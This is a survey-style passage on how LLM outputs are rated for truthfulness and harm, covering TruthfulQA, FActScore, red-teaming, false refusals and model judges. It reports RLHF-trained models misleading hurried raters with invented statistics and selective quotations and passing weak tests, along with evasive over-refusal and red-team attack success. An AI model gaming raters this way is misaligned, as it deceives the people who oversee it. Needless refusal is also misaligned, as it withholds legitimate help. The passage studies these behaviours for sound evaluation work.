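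The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Another outside researcher saw one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7% of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans suspected that both made some mistakes, perhaps because they were short of time. But if even a few percent of the key is debatable, the test cannot reliably separate models that score in the high 90s.

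InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. This comparison was partly unfair to GPT-3, because the question writers had tested draft questions on it and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They produced 437 questions that way and wrote the other 380 without testing them. On the untested questions, InstructGPT was still significantly better, though its advantage was a couple of points smaller.

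The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may have learned them in training. The questions also focus on popular myths. A model could avoid repeating all of them and still invent a court case or get an obscure person's birthplace wrong.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored each answer by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports:

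score = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its responses, counting only the prompts it answers. The researchers asked three models for biographies of 183 people and checked them against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT first split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then labeled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Splitting sentences was worthwhile because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts.

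| Model | Refused to answer | Facts per biography | FActScore | Approximate score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (a later version) | 0.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 34.7 | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 40.8 | 71.5% | 85% |

These 2023 scores are out of date, but they show that irrelevant facts lower the score just as unsupported ones do. PerplexityAI often copied material from its search results that had little to do with the person, and it lost more points for irrelevant facts than for unsupported ones.

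A fact rated "not supported" isn't always false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, they found that annotators had mislabeled three and that one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia. Annotators had rejected seven others after reading the whole page, often because it didn't mention something they expected to find. One was a statement that an actor had given money to charity, which Wikipedia might have omitted.

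Scores also depend on which people the model is asked about. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely covered people to 16% for the most obscure. All three models also made more errors later in their answers, so a rater who checks only the opening sentences will overestimate a model's accuracy.

FActScore rewards caution, because a model can raise its score by saying less. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) corrects for this with a second quantity, recall. It divides the number of supported facts by K, the number a user would like to have, up to a maximum of 1. If P is the share of facts that are supported and R is the recall, the combined score is:

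F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose one answer contains 10 facts, 9 of them supported, and another contains 50, 40 of them supported. The short answer has the higher FActScore, 90% to 80%. A score that combines precision and recall also depends on K, the number of facts the user wants. If K is 40, the short answer scores 36% and the long one 89%. If K is 10, they score 90% and 89%. Because K can change which answer scores higher, testers need to choose it before they see the results.

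### The cost of finding evidence

Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check one biography, or 10 to 15 cents per fact. Annotators could find most of what they needed on one Wikipedia page. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked claims in models' answers to questions against evidence from web pages. This cost about $7.50 per claim, at least 50 times what Min and colleagues paid per fact.

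Most of the work in rating truthfulness is finding the evidence. Two more annotators labeled 50 of these claims using the passage behind the original verdict, and all three labels matched for 94% of them. This shows that people interpret the same passage the same way, but not that the passage was the right evidence.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* also introduced SAFE, an automatic checker that splits an answer into facts, searches Google for each and has a language model compare it with the results. SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample is typical, the crowdworkers mislabeled at least 21% of all the facts, so their labels were an unreliable standard for judging SAFE. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the crowdworkers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation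 Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise found that models with search tools matched known answers better than human annotators did on long factual responses, and suggests that people run short of time and get tired.

Automatic checkers can be too lenient or too strict. The model judge in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* was more lenient than the researchers, while a checker audited for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rejected too many claims. In that audit, two annotators reviewed 300 claims without seeing the checker's labels. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A person can therefore correct most of the errors by reviewing only the rejected claims.

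### Confident answers hide their errors

The dead links that Bai and colleagues' workers overlooked suggest that people rarely do this checking when they vote for the better answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much factual errors affect an overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly from language models, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered the rating much less than refusals to answer, which lowered it most.

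Asking about errors directly helps only if raters can spot them. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving models hidden instructions to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or in an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to serve as experts:

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers' error rate | Experts' error rate | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of experts' |
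|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the experts. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have chosen the assertive style as the most accurate, though it may have been the least accurate.

The experts' rates are uncertain. They checked 300 answers across five styles (the other two varied how complex the language was), or about 60 or fewer per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The experts were also the researchers, who knew what they were testing. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

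The researchers told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. Some probably went by their overall impression. When the researchers showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, although its facts were no less accurate.

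Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings, at 0.68. RLHF could therefore teach a model to sound sure of itself, which would make its remaining errors harder for raters to notice.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could tell when a rater was wrong. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

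The models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with three different rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific reward.** A reward model imitated people's earlier judgments of arguments about such questions.
- **Reading, general reward.** A reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- **Programming.** The model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests of their own.

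For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had people judge the outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it. All raters earned more for correct judgments.

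| Setup | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of outputs that raters judged correct, rose in every setup, while the share that were actually correct barely changed. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setup, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

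Carelessness doesn't explain the increase in errors either. Between 71% and 90% of raters in each setup made more errors on the trained model's outputs. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

Raters' comments and the model's outputs suggest why raters missed errors after the model was trained. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with invented statistics or selected quotations. Its programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

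Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more correct, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Was the training realistic?

The result depends on whether developers would train a model this way. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that they probably would not. During training, the program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story at all. Neither model could determine which answer was right, so the model being trained could earn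 a higher reward only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three setups, reading with the general reward. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as before. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain.

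Wen and colleagues argue, in a reply published with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies also have to shorten long texts. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That problem is real, but the 2024 paper mentioned neither restriction and presented its training as standard practice.

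The critique weakens the claim about training more than the claim about raters. Real people accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers, whatever led the model to write them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that their improved model still got wrong were unusually convincing. They also did little work on the programming experiment. The program in that experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

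Another limit is that the models were small, and rewarding a model for passing two easy tests comes close to teaching it to satisfy a hasty rater. Raters also had only three minutes for the reading task, while most people would need around 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The acceptance rates therefore apply to evaluations with hurried raters, which include many preference evaluations but not a careful review of medical advice.

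### Helping raters catch errors

The easiest remedy is to have raters check for a list of errors before they give an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that the overall scores of raters who did this reflected those errors more closely than the scores of raters who judged freely. This order makes raters give more weight to the errors they notice but doesn't help them notice more.

More time should help, though Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. The answer key for their reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can answer these questions when they read the whole passage. The hurried raters also had the passage, so providing a source is not enough on its own. Marking the relevant sentences saves raters from searching for them, provided that someone other than the model under test selects them, since the model's own quotations were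 part of what misled people.

Experts know more, but they also miss many errors when they work alone. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had proposed, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were real sentences to which the researchers had added an error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The experts labeled only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. Since four-fifths of the test claims contained errors, the experts must have mislabeled between 24% and 49% of the claims with errors.

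News experts did not agree closely either. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests the quality of AI news reporting, their alpha on whether claims were true was 0.39. Hidden test claims like those in *DeepFact* are useful in any evaluation of truthfulness because they can reveal errors that all the raters miss.

A language model can also help a rater by writing a critique that points out possible errors, while the rater still makes the decision. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) developed this approach. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues tested it on subtle, misleading errors, unlike most research on helping raters.

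In *DeepFact*, a newer study, experts first labeled the claims alone, and then a model checked the same claims. When the model's verdict differed from the current label, an expert reviewed the verdict and its evidence and decided which side's reasoning was stronger. Over four rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when they review a dispute than when they label a claim from scratch.

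However, the experts also got to reconsider their answers, which may explain part of the improvement. A fairer comparison would give a second group the same extra time without a model's help. The experts may also have deferred to models that happened to be right, in which case a persuasive but mistaken model would lower their accuracy.

For *NewsBench*, a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and a model judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One claim stated that all restrictions on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. In the other 40%, a rater who trusted the judge would have rejected a sound claim. Testers can measure this risk by including some critiques they know are wrong and counting how often raters accept them.

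## Rating harmlessness

OpenAI asked the people rating InstructGPT whether an output was "potentially harmful", but later dropped the question. Ouyang and colleagues explain that it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text, especially because the prompts came from experiments in the Playground. An abusive paragraph does harm if a company's chatbot sends it to a customer, but a developer might want it to train a filter that detects abuse.

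OpenAI replaced the question with the narrower yes/no questions described earlier, such as whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class or contained sexual or violent content. A rater could mostly answer these from the text.

These questions are proxies for harm, so raters can flag harmless text and miss harmful text. They could flag a battle scene in a novel for violence, though it harms nobody. They could miss a polite email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, because it contains no violence, sex or insults. Raters might mark the email as inappropriate for a customer assistant, but only if they recognize the trick. The customer assistant question also applies the same setting to every prompt, so a horror story could fail even though the customer was writing one.

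### Why ordinary prompts are not enough

Most of the harm flags came up too rarely on InstructGPT's customer prompts to show whether the models differed. If one model produced harmful content in 1 answer per 1,000 and another in 2, raters would find, on average, about three cases from the first and six from the second on a test set of 3,196 prompts. That gap could easily be due to chance. Testers would need about 23,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in rates. Even finding no cases in 3,196 answers would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

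Testers use prompts that are more likely to produce harmful output. Ouyang and colleagues took sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, and had models continue them. Labelers scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 2. They also judged whether it was more toxic than the opening would suggest and how plausibly it continued the text.

When told to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. The researchers chose prompts evenly across the range of toxicity, so very toxic ones were more common than in the full dataset. The scores can therefore be used to compare models, but not to estimate how often a customer would see toxic text.

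### Adversarial prompts and red-teaming

An adversarial prompt is written to draw out harmful output, either by requesting it directly or by disguising the request. In red-teaming, people search for prompts that succeed, often over several turns of conversation. *Llama 2*, Meta's paper on a family of openly released models, reports that red-teamers got harmful output from early versions by asking for a song or story, or by phrasing a request in positive language.

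Evaluations usually report a violation rate, the share of adversarial prompts that produce a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. In an invented example, model X gives harmful answers to 20% of hacking requests and 2% of requests for insults, while model Y does so for 5% and 10%. If 70% of the prompts are about hacking and the rest ask for insults, X has a violation rate of 14.6% and Y has 6.5%. If only 20% are about hacking, X has 5.6% and Y has 9.0%, so changing only the mix of prompts reverses which model appears safer.

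The people who write the prompts determine this mix. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models, but about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. The researchers let workers choose topics they did not find too upsetting, and did not know what expertise the workers had, so subjects that few workers could bear or understand were probably underrepresented. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law.

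The method of attack can matter more than the topic. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) put the same 520 harmful requests to two small Llama models. One automated attack, which adds computer-generated text to the request, succeeded on 4% to 5% of them, according to a human annotator. Another changes the model internally to suppress its tendency to refuse. Eight automatic evaluators all gave this second attack a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than the first.

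Tests with fixed prompts and tests with live attackers can also lead to different conclusions. In earlier tests on fixed prompts, Anthropic found that showing a model examples of good behavior made it safer. When people could adapt their attacks, Ganguli and colleagues found that models shown such examples were not significantly harder to break than plain models.

Training a model on successful attacks makes them less useful for testing it. Meta trained its models on red-teaming data and then checked whether new versions still failed on the prompts that had worked before. On average, each new version resisted 90% of them. This shows that the training worked on known attacks, but not that the model would resist new ones. Fresh red-teaming is a better test of that. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several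 rounds, though this figure still depends on the red-teamers' skill and persistence.

### Three ways to ask about harm

Bai and colleagues had workers try to provoke an assistant and choose the more harmful of its two replies at each turn. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI company, ran a narrower test on Sparrow, a chatbot that searches the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, they gave each participant one written rule, such as not to offer financial advice, asked them to make Sparrow break it, and then asked whether it had. For *Llama 2*, three raters judged each answer the models gave to a fixed set of about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and a majority decided whether the answer was a violation.

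| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more harmful reply (Bai and colleagues) | Which of two replies is worse | Both replies may be harmless, or both dangerous |
| Judge one written rule (Glaese and colleagues) | How often people can make the model break that rule | It misses harms that no rule covers |
| Rate answers to fixed prompts (*Llama 2*) | The violation rate on those prompts | Developers may tune models to the prompts, and attackers cannot adapt |

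Choosing the worse reply helped Anthropic's workers explore a model's weaknesses, because the conversation continued from the reply they chose. But it also meant that the reward model's training data had many examples of what to avoid and few of a skillful response once a conversation had turned dangerous. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They recommended that others have workers choose the better reply, but early attempts at this led to mistakes because having to provoke harmful behavior while picking the least harmful reply confused some workers.

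When people tried to make Sparrow break a chosen rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Developers can use the results for separate rules to see where a model needs improvement. Training made Sparrow more resistant on most rules, but not on those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being, and Sparrow's web searches sometimes turned up convincing support for a bad answer.

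The rules were not meant to cover every harm. When participants looked for any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained one that no specific rule covered. These harms all involved misinformation or information that was dangerous to share. Evaluators can therefore use a general question about harm to find gaps in the rules and specific questions to measure known problems.

*Llama 2*'s raters scored safety and helpfulness on a single five-point scale. A score of 1 meant a severe safety violation and 2 a mild or moderate one. Scores from 3 to 5 meant no violation, with 3 for an unhelpful answer and 5 for a very helpful one. Falcon, another language model, had a violation rate similar to the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's but a much lower average score. Its answers were usually only a sentence or two long, which made them less likely to contain harmful content but also less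 useful.

Falcon did much worse in longer conversations than on single prompts, and the other models also tended to produce more violations in longer conversations. Meta cautions that the results depend on its prompts, guidelines and raters. It organized the prompts by its own risk categories, which probably favored its own models.

### How far raters agree about harm

Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. Agreement among raters about their attacks was low, with a Fleiss's kappa (kappa for several raters) of 0.32, and at most 0.55.

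Asking raters about specific rules can improve their agreement. Glaese and colleagues had pairs of raters judge the same conversations in two ways. When the raters were asked whether the chatbot had said anything harmful, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46). When the researchers asked about each harm rule separately and counted a violation of any of them, alpha rose to 0.53 (0.47 to 0.59). This takes more work, since raters risk fatigue if they judge more than five rules per conversation.

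*Llama 2* reports much higher agreement, averaging 0.92 for its own models, but it uses Gwet's AC2, which, unlike kappa, can stay high when nearly all answers fall into one category. Agreement was lower for models with many violations, such as Vicuna. Raters easily agree that a plain refusal is safe, so high agreement on a cautious model is little evidence of how consistently they would judge borderline answers.

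Wan and colleagues found the same pattern among eight automatic evaluators. All eight classified 918 of the 1,040 answers as unsuccessful attacks and 10 as successful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had counted as successes. The evaluators' overall attack success rates for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than Llama 3, another rated it as less vulnerable, and the human labels showed little difference between the two.

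Some of these disagreements were plain mistakes, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. Others came from different ideas of what counts as harm. One evaluator may ask whether the model did what the attacker wanted, and another whether the output could hurt anyone. For example, when asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote a story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The story fulfilled the request, but hardly anyone would believe it.

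Under the human annotator's guidelines, a response about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps, even if they would not work, while fake news also had to be capable of causing harm. Other researchers could reasonably choose different criteria, and only one person assigned these labels. However, of the 76 papers on red-teaming that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

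A majority vote hides disagreements of this kind. The DICES dataset (2023), which includes the 350 conversations mentioned earlier that were each rated by 123 people, keeps every rater's judgment. Testers can then distinguish an answer that a few people dislike from one that splits raters evenly.

### Separating strict raters from harmful answers

If one rater flags 20% of answers and another flags 5%, the first may be stricter or may have received worse answers. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, can separate these explanations. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to hate speech, using a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. For a question with two possible answers, yes and no, the model can be written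 as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ − α))

P is the probability that a rater answers yes. A higher θ means a more hateful comment, a higher δ means a question about a more extreme kind of hate, and a higher α means a rater who is more reluctant to flag comments. The researchers call α the rater's severity, although "severe" would normally describe a rater who flags more. For questions with more than two answers, the model adds a threshold for each step up the scale.

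In this invented example, two people rate the same comment, with θ = 1:

| Question | Rater who flags readily (α = −1) | Reluctant rater (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it insulting? (δ = 0) | 88% | 50% |
| Does it call for violence? (δ = 2) | 50% | 12% |

A 50% probability of a yes can come from a reluctant rater or from a question that asks about something more extreme. A single rating isn't enough to separate these causes, so the model uses many overlapping ratings. If one person flags less than others do on the same comments and questions, the model attributes the difference to that person. If everyone says yes less often to one question, it attributes the difference to the question. The ratings must overlap enough to put all raters on one scale, so the hate speech collection included 70 comments with more than 200 raters each.

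Testers could apply the same method to answers from language models, so that a model does not look dangerous just because its raters were strict. The correction assumes that each rater is equally strict about everything, which is often false. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier evidence that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they belong to. Members of the targeted group may recognize an insult that others miss, and treating their judgments as strictness would discard useful information.

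The researchers also tested nine language models as raters. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. They applied the general label "hate speech" especially readily, but were generally less likely than their overall strictness predicted to label a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide.

### The conflict with helpfulness

A model can avoid most harm by refusing to answer, so instructions about harm must also specify how much helpfulness to give up to avoid it. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness in training, but in the final evaluation they usually prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness over it. Ouyang and colleagues write that the final evaluation reflected what they really cared about.

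The researchers had not used the same order of priorities in training because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse. The right amount of refusal varies from one application to another, and the model might have learned to refuse innocent requests. As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, which they describe as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. The evaluation could have penalized this behavior, but harmful content was so rare on customer prompts that the new priority probably changed few of the harm comparisons.

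Bai and colleagues measured the conflict directly by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varying the share about helpfulness from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The worse-than-chance results mentioned earlier came from the two extremes. A likely reason is that a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives a higher score to the reply that does what the user asks, and on a red-teaming prompt that reply is usually the more harmful one.

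Training on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data largely resolved the conflict between the two goals, especially for large reward models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its original weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Larger models may be better at telling a dangerous request from a reasonable one, so the conflict comes partly from limited ability and not only from incompatible goals.

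### Counting needless refusals

Some of Anthropic's early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness. Refusing is easier to learn, since the model only has to recognize a risky request. Ganguli and colleagues likewise found that their most attack-resistant models tended to be harmless by being evasive.

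A model that refuses too many requests can still get a good violation rate. Testers can correct for this by also measuring the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses because of misplaced safety concerns. *Llama 2* does not count refusals for other reasons, such as a model's inability to join a video call. Its models falsely refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, even with the most safety training. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that sounded dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. On both sets, the rate rose as Meta added safety data.

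Ordinary prompts show how often a typical user would get a false refusal. Borderline prompts test whether the model responds to the meaning of a request or to alarming words in it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes test sets with both adversarial and borderline prompts, more than 4,000 in all for each language or capability. In one borderline prompt, the user asks how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

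Raters can disagree about which refusals are needless. *Llama 2* shows a model declining to write a silly guide arguing that the moon landing was faked, a request that Meta had classified as disinformation. A rater who thinks such an obvious joke cannot mislead anyone would count this as a false refusal. Testers need to decide how to rate these cases before they compare models, or they could mistake a change in the rating rules for a change in how the models behave.

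Counting refusals also misses the difference between a curt refusal and one that offers safe help. If someone asks how to get into a locked car, a refusal that suggests calling a locksmith may help them more than one that only warns against theft. OpenAI's safe-completions training (2025) is designed to produce this kind of answer by rewarding a model for being as helpful as its safety rules allow. To evaluate it, raters need to score both how harmful and how helpful an answer is, since a label of "refused" or "complied" would not capture the improvement.

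For each version of Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues plotted how often people preferred its answers against how often people could make it break a rule. Combining the two rates into one score requires deciding how many needless refusals are worth one prevented harm. That depends on the use, since a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers face different risks.

### Harms that one answer does not show

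Some harms appear only across many answers. A chatbot may never say that women make bad scientists, yet rarely mention a woman when people ask about notable scientists. Each answer can be accurate and polite, so a rater who sees only one answer has nothing to flag.

Glaese and colleagues found that training against individual rule violations can leave social stereotyping in place or make it worse. They asked Sparrow questions about people from different social groups without giving it enough information to answer, so the right response was "I don't know". Reinforcement learning made Sparrow break fewer rules but raised its average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always following the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often. Testers can look for such patterns by changing only the group named in a prompt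 and comparing hundreds of answers.

Harm can build up over many conversations or appear long after a reply. Months of flattering replies could reinforce a false belief, even if any one of them may do little damage. A user might also assemble dangerous instructions from several conversations that each seem innocent. Someone who follows bad financial advice may not lose money until years later. Raters who judge an answer within minutes can only guess at these effects, so researchers would need to follow users over time to measure them.

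Some harms may be visible in the text only to someone with specialist knowledge. Wan and colleagues noted that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Lack of knowledge can also make an answer look more dangerous than it is, since a layperson cannot tell a working recipe for a poison from a useless one. For such subjects, testers need raters who know the field, and should record which answers those raters could not check.

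## Using language models in place of raters

Testers often replace human raters with a model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, mainly to save time. Professionals need nearly a year of full-time work to grade one model on GDPval, while Arena can rank a new model in under an hour with an automatic substitute for its voters.

### How a model judge works

The judge receives a prompt, one or more answers and usually a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. It returns a score for each answer, a choice between two answers, or a yes/no verdict on one criterion.

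A judge may favor an answer because of where it appears, so testers usually run each comparison in both orders. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If model A always came first, it would seem to win 60% of comparisons. With both orders, A wins 60% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, which averages to 50%. If the two verdicts on a prompt conflict, testers can count the comparison as a tie.

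Putting several criteria into one request saves money but can lower accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that every judge tested this way did worse on long coding sessions when checking four or five criteria at once, often by more than ten points. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

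### How closely judges match people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. As of 2026, whether a language model agrees with people this often depends on the model and the task.

The best judges now check specific criteria about as well as trained annotators. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 criteria for research reports and coding sessions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that the output met and on criteria that it failed:

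| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges would probably do worse on an unfiltered list. Some of the judges' mistakes came from accepting partial evidence. In one example, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refused but quoted the hidden instruction that forbade it to share keys. The criterion was whether the assistant had kept its instructions hidden, but the judge passed it because it was right to refuse.

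Business advice is harder to judge. For Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, 47 specialists wrote 413 questions based on real cases and graded the answers of six models. Two specialists independently graded each answer, which took more than 4,000 hours in all. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not one of the six, then graded the same answers. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones:

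| Rankings compared | Overall preference | Rubric scores | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Judge with one expert | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Judge with the experts' average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The judge agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues call this an artifact of the judge exaggerating the gaps between models, but larger gaps alone cannot raise Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the answers.

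Noise in the experts' scores is a more likely reason. Suppose each expert's score combines a shared standard with independent random error, and two experts' scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.36. A judge that applied the shared standard without random error would have a correlation of √0.36, or 0.6, with each expert. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the judge's scores reflect a better understanding of business than an expert's, since they may just contain less random error.

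The exaggeration does matter for absolute scores. The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but it gave Claude Fable 5 a rubric score of 4.54 out of 5, compared with the experts' 4.14, and Mistral Large 2.72, compared with their 3.04. A company could have used this judge to rank the models, but not to decide whether one met a professional standard.

Small judges can score consistently and still be wrong, so repeating a judgment does not test whether it is right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two models that run on a local computer, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and Llama's were 23 points too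 high on average. Both judges are old, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model, so the result provides little evidence about leading judges.

### Length, format and self-preference

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a judge's bias toward features of the answers themselves, such as length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, averaged their verdicts over both orders and still found a bias toward length. People preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, averaged over twelve criteria, and ten of the judges favored it more often than people did. When people called a tie but judges did not, the judges picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

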